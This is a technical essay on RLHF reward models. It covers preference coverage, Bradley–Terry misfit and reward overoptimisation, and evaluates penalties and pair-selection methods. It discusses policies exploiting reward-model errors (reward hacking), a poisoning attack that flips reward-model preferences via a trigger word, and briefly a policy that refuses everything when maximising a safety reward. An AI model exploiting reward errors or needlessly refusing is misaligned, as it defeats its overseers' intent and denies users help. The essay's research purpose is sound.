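Xing tests whether a single score per model can explain votes from Chatbot Arena. After dropping ties and rarely compared pairs, the data contain 15,001 votes on 74 pairs among 32 language models. If a single score per model explained the votes, the log-odds around any loop of comparisons would add up to zero, apart from sampling noise. The part of the log-odds that violates this rule makes up 4.2% of their total squared size, while noise alone would produce 2.5% on average. The difference is statistically significant (p = 0.008), but the p-value rises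 to 0.06 if ties count as half a win.

The Bradley–Terry model is therefore false for these votes, but the misfit is small. The best scores lose about 0.0034 bits of information per comparison, or perhaps 0.0013 after a rough correction for noise. This is only partly reassuring, because the votes are pooled over many prompts and voters. Pooling can create preference cycles that no individual voter has, and it can average out larger errors on particular kinds of prompt.

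A second dataset gives more direct evidence that β varies. When 25 people judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle, the same physical difference affected some people's choices up to six times as strongly as others'. But this was a perceptual task, and nobody knows whether annotators of language-model responses vary as much.

### Features that change during training

Developers usually train the features together with the last layer, as *Mitigating Reward Hacking in RLHF via Bayesian Non-negative Reward Modeling* (Duan, Rong and colleagues, 2026) describes, so Σ_D depends on the labels. If Σ_D is computed from the original language model's features, it describes the data before training, and training may then amplify some differences and suppress others. If it is computed after training, it shows what the data determine about the last layer given the final features, but not how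 different labels would have changed those features.

Zhu and colleagues extend the linear theory to nonlinear rewards by treating the gradient of the reward with respect to all the network's parameters as the feature vector. A network with billions of parameters then has billions of features but is trained on far fewer comparisons, so Σ_D must have a very large null space. The scores such a model gives new responses depend partly on its initial parameters and the training method.

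A reward model with a linear head is closer to the theory than DPO is. Razin and colleagues analyse how training on one pair changes the reward of another response. With a linear head, the change depends on the responses' hidden representations. If the features are fixed, for example, training on a pair with feature difference z₀ raises the reward of any response whose features φ satisfy φ·z₀ > 0. In DPO, where the policy itself defines the reward, the change also depends on which tokens the responses share. Training on a preferred answer can therefore lower the reward of another answer with a similar meaning but different words.

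### How many directions trained models use

The argument for covering only the space the features occupy would be much stronger if, for real reward models, most of the variation lay in a few hundred directions. We could check this from the eigenvalues of Σ_D, but it isn't clear whether anyone has published them for a widely used reward model.

Theoretical work often assumes full rank instead. For example, *Bradley-Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary* (2025) takes its feature covariance matrices to have full rank provided that the samples don't all lie in a lower-dimensional hyperplane. That condition nearly always holds with enough noisy numerical data, but even with full rank, the data may cover some directions thinly.

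The *effective rank* is a better summary. It can be defined as the square of the sum of the eigenvalues divided by the sum of their squares, and it equals d when all d eigenvalues are equal. For the 1% mixture in the running example, the eigenvalues are about 0.995, 0.495 and 0.005, so the effective rank is 1.8, although the rank is 3.

The calculation needs only the last-layer features of the training pairs. *Rethinking Diverse Human Preference Learning through Principal Component Analysis* (2025) already breaks preferences into components using the final linear layer. Principal component analysis finds the eigenvectors of a covariance matrix, so applying it to feature differences without subtracting their mean would give the eigenvalues of Σ_D. Judging coverage would also require the feature differences that the trained policy produces, since a low effective rank is harmless if the policy's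 responses vary only in the same few directions.

### Overoptimisation

Without these measurements, most evidence comes from what happens when developers select responses by learned reward. The simplest method is *best-of-N selection*, in which a language model writes N responses to a prompt and the developer keeps the one with the highest learned reward.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022), in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, used a reward model with 6 billion parameters in place of human annotators. They trained smaller reward models on its labels and measured how the large model's reward changed as they optimised the small ones. For best-of-N selection, the gain was close to

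d_KL(α − β_o·d_KL), where d_KL = √(log N − (N − 1)/N)

and α and β_o are fitted constants. The expression under the square root is the KL divergence from the original policy. The gain rises until d_KL reaches α/(2β_o) and then falls.

Since a model produced the labels, human inattention can't be the only cause of overoptimisation. But the small models had different features from the large one, and their training data covered only some responses, so the experiment can't distinguish the effects of non-linearity from those of missing coverage.

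Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023) found more direct signs of missing coverage in *Helping or Herding?* They trained reward models on the same comparisons from different starting points. The models performed similarly on data like the training set but gave quite different rewards to responses from a policy trained using one of the models. Linear models with uncovered directions would differ in the same way, because training leaves the null component of each model's θ at its initial value.

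Combining several reward models reduced overoptimisation in their experiments, especially when the models came from separately pretrained networks. Some overoptimisation remained because all the models sometimes made the same mistake. Models with different starting points should make different errors in uncovered directions, so a shared mistake suggests biased labels or features that miss something important. It could also come from pretraining, if every network starts with the same tendency.

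*Reward Model Interpretability via Optimal and Pessimal Tokens* (2025) looks for the influence of pretraining in finished reward models by comparing how they rank one-word answers to the question "What, in one word, is the greatest thing ever?" Models with similar positions on a reward-model leaderboard gave similar rankings, and a shared base model increased the similarity slightly. In the regression that fitted best, the coefficients were 0.69 for leaderboard position and 0.05 for the base model. The paper concludes that reward models inherit biases from their base models. This would make sense if preference comparisons left part of the reward undetermined, but the effect is small and its reported significance is weak.

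### A linear account of best-of-N selection

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, analyse best-of-N selection when the learned reward is right in only some directions. The true reward θ*·φ and the learned reward θ̂·φ are both linear in the features φ, and they agree on every vector in a subspace V. The true reward has no weight outside V. The features of the N responses are drawn independently from a Gaussian with mean zero and covariance Σ.

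Let θ̂_N be the part of θ̂ outside V. Choosing the truly best response gives an expected reward of ‖θ*‖_Σ·M_N, where M_N is the expected maximum of N standard normal variables, about √(2 log N) for large N. Choosing the response with the highest learned reward gives this amount multiplied by

1/√(1 + ‖θ̂_N‖²_Σ/‖θ*‖²_Σ)

because the learned reward is then the true reward plus independent noise. (This also requires the features inside and outside V to be uncorrelated, which Yu and colleagues use in the proof but don't list as an assumption.)

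In the running example, V is spanned by (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). If θ* = (1, 1, 1), θ̂ = (2, 0, 1), and the three features are independent standard normal variables, the factor is 1/√(1 + 2/3), or 0.77. Best-of-N selection therefore achieves 77% of the possible gain for any N.

Yu and colleagues then subtract a penalty proportional to the length of the part of φ outside V. If the penalty is strong enough, the learner's expected loss has a bound that doesn't depend on N, while the loss of ordinary best-of-N selection grows like √(log N). In the example, the bound is 1.13, and the ordinary loss exceeds it once N passes about 300. The method is a form of pessimism, but it computes its penalty from the features of sampled responses rather than from a confidence set for θ.

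This model can't explain the pattern that Gao and colleagues found. M_N is about 1.3 times d_KL for every N from 2 to 512, so the true reward in the model is almost exactly proportional to d_KL. The model therefore reproduces the first term of their formula but not the second, and the reward never falls. More generally, if the two rewards are jointly Gaussian with mean zero, the expected true reward of the chosen response never changes direction as N grows.

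True reward can rise and then fall as the number of candidates grows, even when the true and learned rewards are both linear, if the features aren't Gaussian. Suppose one response in a thousand has a style that the preference data doesn't cover, that the learned reward overrates, and that people dislike. With ten candidates, this style rarely appears, so selection works well. With several thousand, it almost always appears and gets the highest learned reward, so the selected response is one people dislike.

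### A penalty for unfamiliar responses

In practice V is unknown, so Yu and colleagues train a small network to predict the reward model's hidden state on typical responses from the language model. They treat a large prediction error on a new response as a sign that the response is unfamiliar, and subtract a multiple of the squared error from its reward. They prove that in a simple linear version, the squared error approximates the squared length of the part of φ outside the subspace spanned by the typical responses.

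They tested the method with a 3-billion-parameter Llama model and an open-source reward model. They trained the predictor on responses to school-level mathematics problems from GSM8K and tested it on those problems and two harder benchmarks. The table shows the percentage of correct answers at the best N and at N = 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K, best | GSM8K, N = 512 | MATH-500, best | MATH-500, N = 512 | BIG-Bench Hard, best | BIG-Bench Hard, N = 512 |
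|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3 | 71.5 | 11.5 | 8.5 | 17.3 | 1.7 |
| Penalty alone | 81.3 | 80.3 | 13.6 | 11.9 | 22.9 | 22.1 |
| Reward and penalty | 82.6 | 81.1 | 12.3 | 10.1 | 18.5 | 11.0 |

The penalty reduces overoptimisation but doesn't remove it. Yu and colleagues describe the gains on GSM8K as increasing steadily with N, but accuracy with the combined score falls by 1.5 points from its peak. On the two harder benchmarks, ignoring the reward altogether works best.

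These results are weaker evidence for the subspace theory than they seem. The theory assumes that the learned reward is correct on the subspace that the predictor learns. In the experiments, the predictor learns the space of typical responses to GSM8K problems, and nobody checked whether the reward model's training comparisons covered the same space. How typical a response looks in some direction doesn't show whether annotators judged responses in that direction.

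Some of the penalty's improvement may also come simply from avoiding badly formatted answers, since typical responses usually follow the requested format. Yu and colleagues show an incorrect response that ignored the format but that the reward model ranked first out of 1,000. The penalty moved it to 996th. On a different problem, the penalty moved a correct answer in the requested format from 976th to first.

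But accuracy depends on which features the predictor learns to match. On GSM8K at N = 512, accuracy never exceeded 74.9% when the predictor matched a random network, compared with 81.0% when it matched the reward model's features. This suggests that the hidden states of reward models contain useful information about which responses are unfamiliar.

### Editing the reward head

If errors lie along a few directions of the last layer, a developer should be able to remove them by changing θ̂ alone. Liu, Bo and colleagues (2026) tried this in *HARVE* on eight open reward models with 0.6 to 20 billion parameters. They built a benchmark of 1,203 pairs, each with a good response and a "hacked" one that looks similar but contains a flaw, such as an invented authority or a missing caveat. The models preferred the good response in 68% to 84% of the test pairs. The models did far worse than chance on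 some types of flaw, and one chose correctly only 21% of the time when the hacked response left out necessary caveats.

For each model, Liu and colleagues picked the three or four types of flaw on which it performed worst. For each type, they took the training pairs on which the model was fooled and averaged the hidden state of the hacked response minus that of the good one. These averages span a small subspace, and if P is the projection onto it, the edited head is

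θ_new = θ̂ − αPθ̂

With α = 1, the new head has no weight in the subspace. With α > 1, its weight there has the opposite sign from the original head's, so it penalises features that the original head rewarded.

On the targeted flaws, the models preferred the good response 21.1 percentage points more often after the edit. This was 13.7 points better than retraining the models with similar examples. The average score on a separate benchmark rose by 2.4 points. The paper states that performance on the other flaws improved for all eight models, but its results show a decline of 0.4 to 1.9 points for three of them.

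The success of such a small edit shows that many errors share a few directions in the last layer, but not why the original weights in those directions were wrong. The training comparisons may never have varied in these directions, in which case the weights were arbitrary. Or they may have varied often, with annotators who preferred confident answers to carefully qualified ones. Liu and colleagues didn't check which was true or train a policy on the edited models.

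The best α ranged from 1.10 to 2.50 across the models. If the true reward had no weight in these directions, as Yu and colleagues assume for V, α = 1 would be the natural choice. A larger value suggests that these features are harmful, but α is partly larger because Liu and colleagues chose it to raise the score on pairs where the hacked response is always wrong.

They also split each direction into a part related to general style and the rest. On average, removing only the style part lowered the score on targeted flaws by 0.8 points, removing only the rest raised it by 5.3, and removing the full direction raised it by 16.7. They take this as a sign that the directions interact. But the score counts only which response in a pair has the higher reward, so even if the reward is perfectly linear, two changes that are each too small to reverse a pair can reverse it together.

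### Telling the explanations apart

*Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) shows that similar failures can have different causes. It reverses reward models' preferences with edits that keep each response's meaning. One method rewords the parts of a response that most affect the reward until the preference flips. Annotators seldom compare two wordings of the same answer, so missing coverage is a plausible explanation. Another method adds a meaningless trigger word to the prompt of a model whose training data an attacker has poisoned. Those data cover the trigger, but their labels are wrong. This also shows that prompts and responses interact in the features, because a feature of the prompt alone would cancel out when comparing two responses to the same prompt.

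A researcher could separate the main explanations by freezing a reward model's features and studying the pairs on which it fails. For each failing pair, they would compute z and its residual outside the range of the training data's Σ_D, or the factor ‖z‖_{Σ_D⁻¹} if Σ_D has full rank. They would then refit the last layer from several starting points, and refit it again after experts had carefully relabelled the original training pairs.

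| Cause of the error | Coverage of the failing pair | Effect of a new starting point | Effect of careful relabelling |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uncovered direction | Poor | Error changes | Error remains |
| Biased or inattentive labels | Good | Error remains | Error disappears |
| Reward not linear in the features | Good | Error remains | Error remains |

In the running example, a wrong sign on (1, −1, 0) has the first cause if all comparisons have z = (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1), and the second if annotators compared responses that differed only in accuracy but didn't notice the difference.

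The refits must run to convergence without a ridge penalty, since a penalty would give them all the same null component regardless of starting point. Real errors may also have more than one cause. Poor coverage of a direction, for instance, magnifies the error from even a slight non-linearity, so fixing the labels or the coverage alone might correct only part of the error.

The pairs from Liu and colleagues would suit this test well. In the professional categories, lawyers wrote or revised the good responses and law students reviewed every pair, so it's fairly clear which response should score higher. The researcher would also need the comparisons used to train the reward model.

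## Whether a KL penalty or new comparisons can replace coverage

When a reward model fails because its training pairs didn't cover some feature direction, a developer can either keep the policy away from the affected responses or collect comparisons that cover them. RLHF already uses a KL penalty to discourage the policy from moving away from the reference policy, but theorists disagree about whether this is enough to keep it away from those responses.

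### Fast learning under a KL penalty

The argument for a KL penalty is that it reduces the loss caused by small reward errors. A greedy policy that misjudges a reward difference by 0.1 can choose the wrong response and lose up to 0.1. The same error only slightly shifts a KL-regularised policy's probabilities, and we saw that this policy's loss is at most Δ²/(8β), where Δ is the largest error in any reward difference. With β = 1, the loss is at most 0.00125 when Δ = 0.1 and at most 0.0000125 when Δ = 0.01. Sampling error shrinks like 1/√n, where n is the number of comparisons, so the loss should shrink like 1/n. Reaching a loss of ε should then take on the order of 1/ε comparisons instead of 1/ε².

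*Sharp Analysis for KL-Regularized Contextual Bandits and RLHF* (Zhao, Ye and colleagues, 2024) proves such a rate for a two-stage method. The developer first collects comparisons between the reference policy's responses, fits a reward to them, and trains a policy on that reward. The developer then collects comparisons between the new policy's responses and refits the reward to both batches. The first batch needs D²/β² comparisons and the second needs 1/(βε), each multiplied by e^B·log N, where B bounds the reward and log N measures the size of the class of reward functions.

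D² is the coverage coefficient. For linear rewards it is at most the largest value, over all prompts and responses, of

‖φ(x, a) − φ̄(x)‖²_{V⁻¹}

where φ̄(x) is the average feature vector of the reference policy's responses to x, and V is the covariance matrix of the features around these averages. A response that differs from the average in a thinly covered direction makes this value large, so the assumption is close to the full-rank condition. Even with the best possible reference policy, D² is of order d. With 4,000 features and β = 0.2, D²/β² is then about 100,000. Since log N is also of order d, the first batch runs to hundreds of millions of comparisons.

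The first batch must be large enough to bring the reward error below about β for every response. The intermediate policy then gives each response a probability within a factor of e⁴ of the final policy's, so the second batch contains the kinds of responses that the final policy will produce. This result therefore doesn't show that a penalty replaces coverage. Once the data cover every direction, though, extra accuracy takes relatively few comparisons, because D² is added to the number needed for accuracy instead of multiplying it.

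*Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* does without the second batch. As in the analysis by Song and colleagues, bounded rewards limit how far the policy can move. If they lie between 0 and 1, no response's probability changes by a factor of more than e^(1/β). The paper proves that the plain maximum-likelihood estimate, without any pessimism, leads to a loss of at most ε with probability at least 1 − δ if

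n ≥ 6C·e^(2/β + 1)·log(N/δ)/(βε)

where C is the largest ratio between a pair's probability under the reference policy and its probability in the data. The paper calls this single-policy coverage, but the policy in question is the reference policy, not a good one. (The printed definition uses the frequencies in the finite dataset, which would make C infinite if the reference policy could write any response that the dataset lacks. The proof presumably needs only the distribution that generated the data, in which case C = 1 when all pairs come from the reference policy.)

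The factor e^(2/β) matters a great deal in practice. For C = 1 and ε = 0.1, the theorem requires the following number of comparisons, multiplied by log(N/δ):

| β | Comparisons, as a multiple of log(N/δ) |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1,200 |
| 0.5 | 18,000 |
| 0.2 | 18 million |
| 0.1 | 790 billion |

*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* gives the usual range for the penalty strength β as 0.01 to 0.1. The guarantee is practical at β = 1, but there is little to learn because the untrained reference policy already has a loss of at most 0.125. The simulations in the greedy-sampling paper use β = 1 and collect data online, so they don't test whether a weak penalty is safe with a fixed dataset.

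*Fast Rates for Offline Q-Learning with KL Regularization* (Hao, Jiang and Qiu, October 2026) shows the same trade-off in tasks with H steps, a finite number of states and actions, and observed rewards instead of preference labels. Q-learning estimates the value of each action in each state and updates the estimate after every observed step. With a KL penalty and no pessimism, it needs a number of trajectories proportional to e^(H(H+1)/β)/ε. For five steps and β = 1, the exponential factor is about ten trillion. Adding pessimism removes that factor and keeps the 1/ε rate. So pessimism isn't necessary for the fast rate, but without it the guarantee is useful only for very short tasks or very strong penalties.

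Hao and colleagues assume only that the data cover the best KL-regularised policy. This assumption is stronger than it sounds, because that policy gives some probability to every action the reference policy might take. The data therefore have to include all of those actions in the states the KL-regularised policy visits.

### A stronger penalty

Huang, Zhan and colleagues (2024), in *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, argue that the KL penalty is too weak. They ask whether overoptimisation happens because the data lack the necessary information or because algorithms use the data badly, and they blame the algorithms for much of it. Their alternative is based on the chi-squared divergence, which penalises a policy in proportion to

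C_π = average of π(a | x)/π_ref(a | x) over responses from π

C_π limits how much a reward model's error can grow when the policy changes. Let m be the model's mean squared error on the reference policy's responses, ignoring a per-prompt constant that affects all policies equally. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average error on the responses of π is at most √(C_π·m), which is never more than βC_π + m/(4β). Therefore, if we subtract βC_π from a policy's estimated reward, which is a form of pessimism, the result can exceed the true reward by at most m/(4β), whichever policy we choose.

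The KL divergence averages the logarithm of the same ratio, so it grows far more slowly. For example, the reference policy uses the unusual style from earlier once in a million responses, and the learned reward overrates it by 3. With β = 0.2, the KL-regularised policy uses it in about three responses out of four. The KL penalty is then 2.0, less than the apparent gain of 2.3. The chi-squared penalty for the same policy would be over 100,000.

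Huang and colleagues build this penalty into DPO by replacing log(π/π_ref) in the loss with π/π_ref + log(π/π_ref) and limiting how large the resulting reward differences can be. They keep the logarithm because a pure chi-squared penalty can reduce a response's probability to exactly zero, and DPO then can't express rewards through probabilities. The best policy under the combined penalty can raise a response's probability by a factor of order 1 + R/β, where R is the largest reward, compared with e^(R/β) under KL alone. With the combined penalty, the best policy would use the unusual style about 13 times in a million responses.

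Like other forms of pessimism, a stronger penalty can suppress a style that people prefer. Even if people did prefer this style by 3 units of reward, the policy would use it only 13 times in a million.

Huang and colleagues prove that their method competes with every policy π at once. To come within ε of the reward of π, it needs a number of comparisons of order

V²·e^(4R)·C_π·log(N/δ)/ε²

where V bounds the reward differences that the policy class can express, and N now counts the candidate policies. The exponential term depends on R and not on R/β, so weakening the penalty doesn't make it explode. But the best β depends on C_π, which the developer doesn't know, and a β chosen without this knowledge gives a bound with C_π² in place of C_π.

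Huang and colleagues also dispute the guarantee for Liu and colleagues' method, which adds an imitation loss to DPO. They say the guarantee requires the set of available policies to be convex, which is unrealistic for language models, and fails otherwise.

### Two measures of loss

Much of the disagreement comes from how the papers measure loss. Zhao and colleagues, the greedy-sampling paper and Hao and colleagues measure it in reward minus the KL penalty, while Huang and colleagues measure it in reward alone. Suppose two responses are equally likely under the reference policy and one has a reward 1 higher than the other. With β = 1, the best KL-regularised policy produces the better response 73% of the time. This policy has zero loss by the first measure but a loss of 0.27 by the second, because always producing the better response would raise the average reward by 0.27.

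We can convert one guarantee into the other. If a policy π̂ is within ε of the best regularised value, then for any other policy π

reward of π − reward of π̂ ≤ ε + β·KL(π‖π_ref)

because the regularised value of π̂ is at least that of π minus ε, and its reward is at least its regularised value. To make the right-hand side small, we have to reduce β along with ε. The factor e^(2/β) in the greedy-sampling bound then grows exponentially in 1/ε, and the fast rate is lost.

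For the policy that always chooses the better of two equally likely responses, the KL divergence is log 2. A total loss of 0.1, split evenly between the two terms, requires β to be about 0.07. The guarantee in the greedy-sampling theorem then requires about 5 × 10¹⁵ log(N/δ) comparisons. With R = 1 and V = 2, the bound for the chi-squared method is about 44,000 log(N/δ), up to an unstated constant. These numbers compare the guarantees rather than the algorithms' actual performance, since choosing between two common responses would not take quadrillions of labels.

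| Analysis | Measure of loss | What the data must cover | Data needed for a loss of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zhao and colleagues | Reward minus KL penalty | Every feature direction, then the intermediate policy's responses | D²/β² + 1/(βε) |
| *Greedy Sampling Is Provably Efficient for RLHF* | Reward minus KL penalty | The reference policy's pairs | C·e^(2/β)/(βε) |
| Hao and colleagues, no pessimism | Reward minus KL penalty | The best regularised policy's actions | e^(H(H+1)/β)/(βε) |
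| Hao and colleagues, with pessimism | Reward minus KL penalty | The best regularised policy's actions | 1/(βε) |
| Huang and colleagues | Reward | The responses of the policy used for comparison | C_π/ε² |

The last column leaves out factors for the range of rewards and the size of the problem.

The right measure depends on why the developer wants the penalty. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* treats staying close to the reference policy as part of the goal, because a policy that only maximises reward loses the diversity a generative model should have. For example, a policy that maximised a "safety reward" might refuse to answer anything. The InstructGPT researchers, however, added their penalty to counter overoptimisation. For a developer with that aim, the penalty is only a safeguard and success means higher true reward, so the argument of Huang and colleagues is more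 relevant.

Both penalties are limited because neither depends on features. In the running example, suppose the reference policy chooses equally between two responses that differ by (1, −1, 0), while the labelled pairs differ only by (1, 1, 0) or (0, 0, 1). If the true vector is (0, 2, 1) and the estimate is (2, 0, 1), a KL-regularised policy with β = 1 chooses the worse response 88% of the time. This policy is close to the reference policy, with a divergence of 0.33, but its regularised loss is 1.52. The chi-squared version chooses the worse response 74% of the time. The theorems don't cover this case because they require the data to include the reference policy's own pairs. Pessimism based on Σ_D would account for the uncertainty.

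Both penalties can also be too strict. They discourage a rare response with z = (2, 2, −1) as much as an equally rare one with z = (1, −1, 0), even though the data determine the reward difference for the first response exactly.

### Choosing which pairs to compare

No penalty can reveal the reward along a null direction, so the alternative is to collect comparisons that do. A simple rule is to consider many candidate pairs and label the one for which

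‖z‖²_{M⁻¹} = zᵀ(Σ_D + λI)⁻¹z

is largest. This is the pair whose reward difference is most uncertain. In the running example with λ = 0.01, the value is 200 for (1, −1, 0), about 50 for (1, 0, 0), and about 2 for both (1, 1, 0) and (0, 0, 1). The rule therefore picks the null direction.

New comparisons also help more when they lie along the null direction itself. In the earlier example, 1% of the comparisons had z = (1, 0, 0), and the squared factor for (1, −1, 0) was 402 with λ = 0. If that 1% had z = (1, −1, 0) instead, the factor would be 100, so the same precision would take about a quarter as many comparisons.

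The rule has a second justification. Adding a comparison to a dataset of n pairs multiplies the determinant of nM by 1 + ‖z‖²_{M⁻¹}/n, and a larger determinant reduces the volume of the confidence set. A *D-optimal design* is a set of comparisons that maximises this determinant. *Efficient Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the idea to batches. Its algorithm collects many unlabelled pairs of trajectories, then uses an approximate D-optimal design to select the informative ones. The target is the determinant that would result from labelling every pair once.

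These calculations ignore how informative each label is. *Towards Optimality in Active Preference Learning* (2026) favours near-ties, pairs with a small reward difference, because their labels are hardest to predict. Under the Bradley–Terry model, a label's information is zzᵀ times the slope of the logistic function at the reward difference, so it depends on both the size of z and how close the pair is to a tie. With θ* = (2, 0, 1), a pair with z = (3, −3, 0) has nine times the squared norm of one with z = (1, −1, 0), but its reward difference is 6 instead of 2, so its label carries about a fifth as much information. A near-tie between two almost identical responses also carries very little information, because z is close to zero. A developer has to guess the reward differences to choose near-ties, but can compute the norm of z without any labels.

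The best rule for choosing new comparisons may depend on how noisy the labels are. *Alternative Strategies for Active Learning with Bayesian Bradley Terry Model* (Jayasinghe, Walton and colleagues, 2026) compares rules for choosing which pieces of student work assessors should judge next. In simulations, a rule based on entropy recovers the ranking best at low to moderate noise, but a rule designed to separate the estimated scores does better at the highest noise level. The simulations rank a fixed set of items, so the results may not carry over to reward models.

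### Optimal designs

A developer can decide in advance what share of the labels each kind of pair should get, instead of choosing pairs one at a time. A *G-optimal design* minimises the largest value of ‖z‖²_{Σ_D⁻¹} over all candidate pairs. As we saw, this largest value can't be less than d, and a theorem by Kiefer and Wolfowitz shows that some design reaches d.

In the running example, suppose the candidates are (1, 1, 0), (0, 0, 1) and (1, −1, 0). Giving each a third of the comparisons makes the squared factor equal to 3 for all of them. With θ* = (2, 0, 1), estimating the reward difference on (1, −1, 0) with a standard error of 0.1 takes about 2,900 comparisons, compared with 383,000 for the mixture with 1% of pairs along (1, 0, 0).

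Language models complicate this because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt. *Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* constructs a design in two steps, first over the responses to each prompt and then over prompts. The first step achieves d for each prompt, but the paper guarantees only d² for the combined design. With d = 4,000 features, the guarantee is 16 million instead of 4,000. Whether a better choice of prompts would reduce this to order d is an open question. The construction also requires solving a separate design problem for every prompt.

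A G-optimal design treats all candidate pairs as equally important. Han, Goyal and Ma (2026), in *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?*, instead weight directions by how much they affect the final policy. They prove upper and lower bounds on the loss of a DPO-trained policy that are both proportional to

tr(I·Σ_D†)/n

tr is the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries, and Σ_D† is the pseudo-inverse, which inverts the positive eigenvalues and keeps the zero eigenvalues at zero. For a linear policy, the matrix I is the feature covariance of the best policy's responses. A developer doesn't know that policy before collecting labels, so Han and colleagues use the reference policy instead.

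The pseudo-inverse can make a dataset that misses a direction look better than one that covers them all. In the running example, the original dataset scores 3 on the trace because the null direction contributes nothing. The even design covers all three directions but scores 6, which looks worse. The bounds avoid this problem by assuming that the design covers every direction in which candidate responses differ, but the printed minimisation problem doesn't include this as a constraint. A developer who uses the criterion has to impose the constraint or add λI, where I is the identity matrix, before inverting. With λ = 0.01, the original dataset scores about 103 and the even design 5.9.

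Han and colleagues tested the method in several settings:

- In synthetic problems, sampling pairs according to the reference policy's probabilities did poorly, and in the simplest problem it improved little with more labels. Their design came close to one computed from the true parameters.
- With GPT-2-large and film reviews, they chose 175 comparisons, either from 1,000 prompts with two responses each or by picking one pair from eight responses to each of 175 prompts. Both choices gave a better trade-off between reward and KL divergence than arbitrary pairs.
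- With a 2.8-billion-parameter Pythia model, they chose 80,400 or 96,480 of the 160,800 pairs in Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. GPT-4.1 preferred the resulting models' answers more often than those of models trained on equally many arbitrary pairs.

The synthetic result is the most worrying for common practice, because datasets are often built by drawing both responses from the reference policy. The language-model results are encouraging, but the models are small and old by 2026 standards. Those experiments also measure only the quality of the final policy, so they don't show whether the gain came from covering missing directions.

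### Collecting comparisons from the current policy

The other approach is to choose new comparisons during training. *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* argues that standard offline methods need uniform coverage of all prompts and responses, which is extremely hard to achieve. It proposes repeated rounds of DPO, in which people or an external model label new responses after each update. One policy is optimized for the current reward estimate, and a second explores by producing responses whose rewards are most uncertain relative to those of the first policy's responses. This applies the largest-norm rule to whole policies. A policy trained with this method from a 7-billion-parameter Zephyr model reached a 34.79% win rate on AlpacaEval 2.

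*Coverage Improvement and Fast Convergence of On-policy Preference Learning* (January 2026) compares offline and on-policy learning. It measures coverage by the smallest C for which the feature covariance under the target policy is at most C times the covariance under the sampling policy, and takes the worst case over policies within a distance R of the target. Its lower bound implies that, with a fixed dataset from the reference policy, any method may need on the order of C/ε² comparisons to estimate θ* to within ε. On-policy DPO, which draws each new batch from the latest policy, needs the larger of R²/ε² and C·log(R/ε) comparisons, up to logarithmic factors.

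On-policy learning does better because coverage improves as it goes. The first batch moves the policy closer to the target, so the second batch contains more of the responses that matter, and so on. Suppose R = 10 and C = e¹⁰, or about 22,000. Ignoring constants and the number of features, these are the comparisons needed:

| Error ε | Fixed dataset | On-policy DPO |
|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2.2 million | 100,000 |
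| 0.01 | 220 million | 1 million |

The exponential separation in overhead that the paper reports applies only to the factor that multiplies C, which falls from 1/ε² to log(1/ε). The total for on-policy DPO also contains R²/ε², so for small ε the saving levels off at a factor of about C/R².

The lower bound is also relevant to the dispute about KL penalties. When error is measured by KL divergence from the target policy, the bound falls like C/n, which agrees with the fast rates. But if rewards range from 0 to 1, C can be as large as about e^(1/β). Some of the exponential factor in the greedy-sampling bound therefore seems unavoidable with a fixed dataset.

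On-policy DPO still needs coverage at the start, because its first batch also has to contain about C comparisons. The paper's two-round variant removes this requirement by drawing half of each batch from the optimal design described above. It needs on the order of dR²/ε² comparisons, and the theorem applies only when ε is below about 1/d. With 4,000 features and R = 10, that means trillions of comparisons. The variant mainly reduces the number of rounds, from on the order of d with the exploration method in *Iterative Preference Learning from Human Feedback* to two.

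### What new comparisons can't reach

New labels cost money, and each round of collection delays training. Zhao and colleagues cite this as a reason to prefer two batches to continuous collection. Han and colleagues point out that generating more candidate responses is much cheaper than labelling them, though they don't give prices. A developer with a small labelling budget can therefore still search a large pool for pairs that differ along uncovered directions.

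Sampling new comparisons from the current policy corrects overrated responses much better than underrated ones. If the learned reward overrates an unusual style, the new policy uses it often, and annotators can mark it down in the next round. But the policy stops producing good responses that the reward underrates, so annotators may never see them. Suppose a prompt has only two possible responses, equally likely under the reference policy, and the learned reward wrongly scores the better one 2 points lower. With β = 0.2, the new policy produces the better response about once in 22,000 samples. Among 10,000 pairs drawn from this policy, about one would compare the two responses, versus about 5,000 if the pairs came from the reference policy.

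The convergence theorem for on-policy DPO assumes that the target policy's own responses vary in every direction, which rules out the worst cases. A policy that produces responses in only one style doesn't satisfy this assumption. Keeping some reference-policy responses in each batch, or adding pairs from an optimal design, protects against losing a direction that the reference policy covered.

Neither helps if the available responses never differ in that direction. If every model in use writes longer answers whenever it writes more accurate ones, the pool contains no pair with z = (1, −1, 0) for a selection rule to choose. Han and colleagues make the same point about pools of near-duplicates, where some directions remain unlearnable however many labels the developer buys. The developer first needs to obtain new responses, perhaps by asking an expert to shorten an accurate answer without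 removing anything important.

Comparing the original answer with the shortened one doesn't help either if the feature map gives both the same vector. Then z = 0, and the linear model predicts an even split whatever θ is. Even if annotators strongly prefer one answer, a linear reward can't represent that preference until the developer changes the features.
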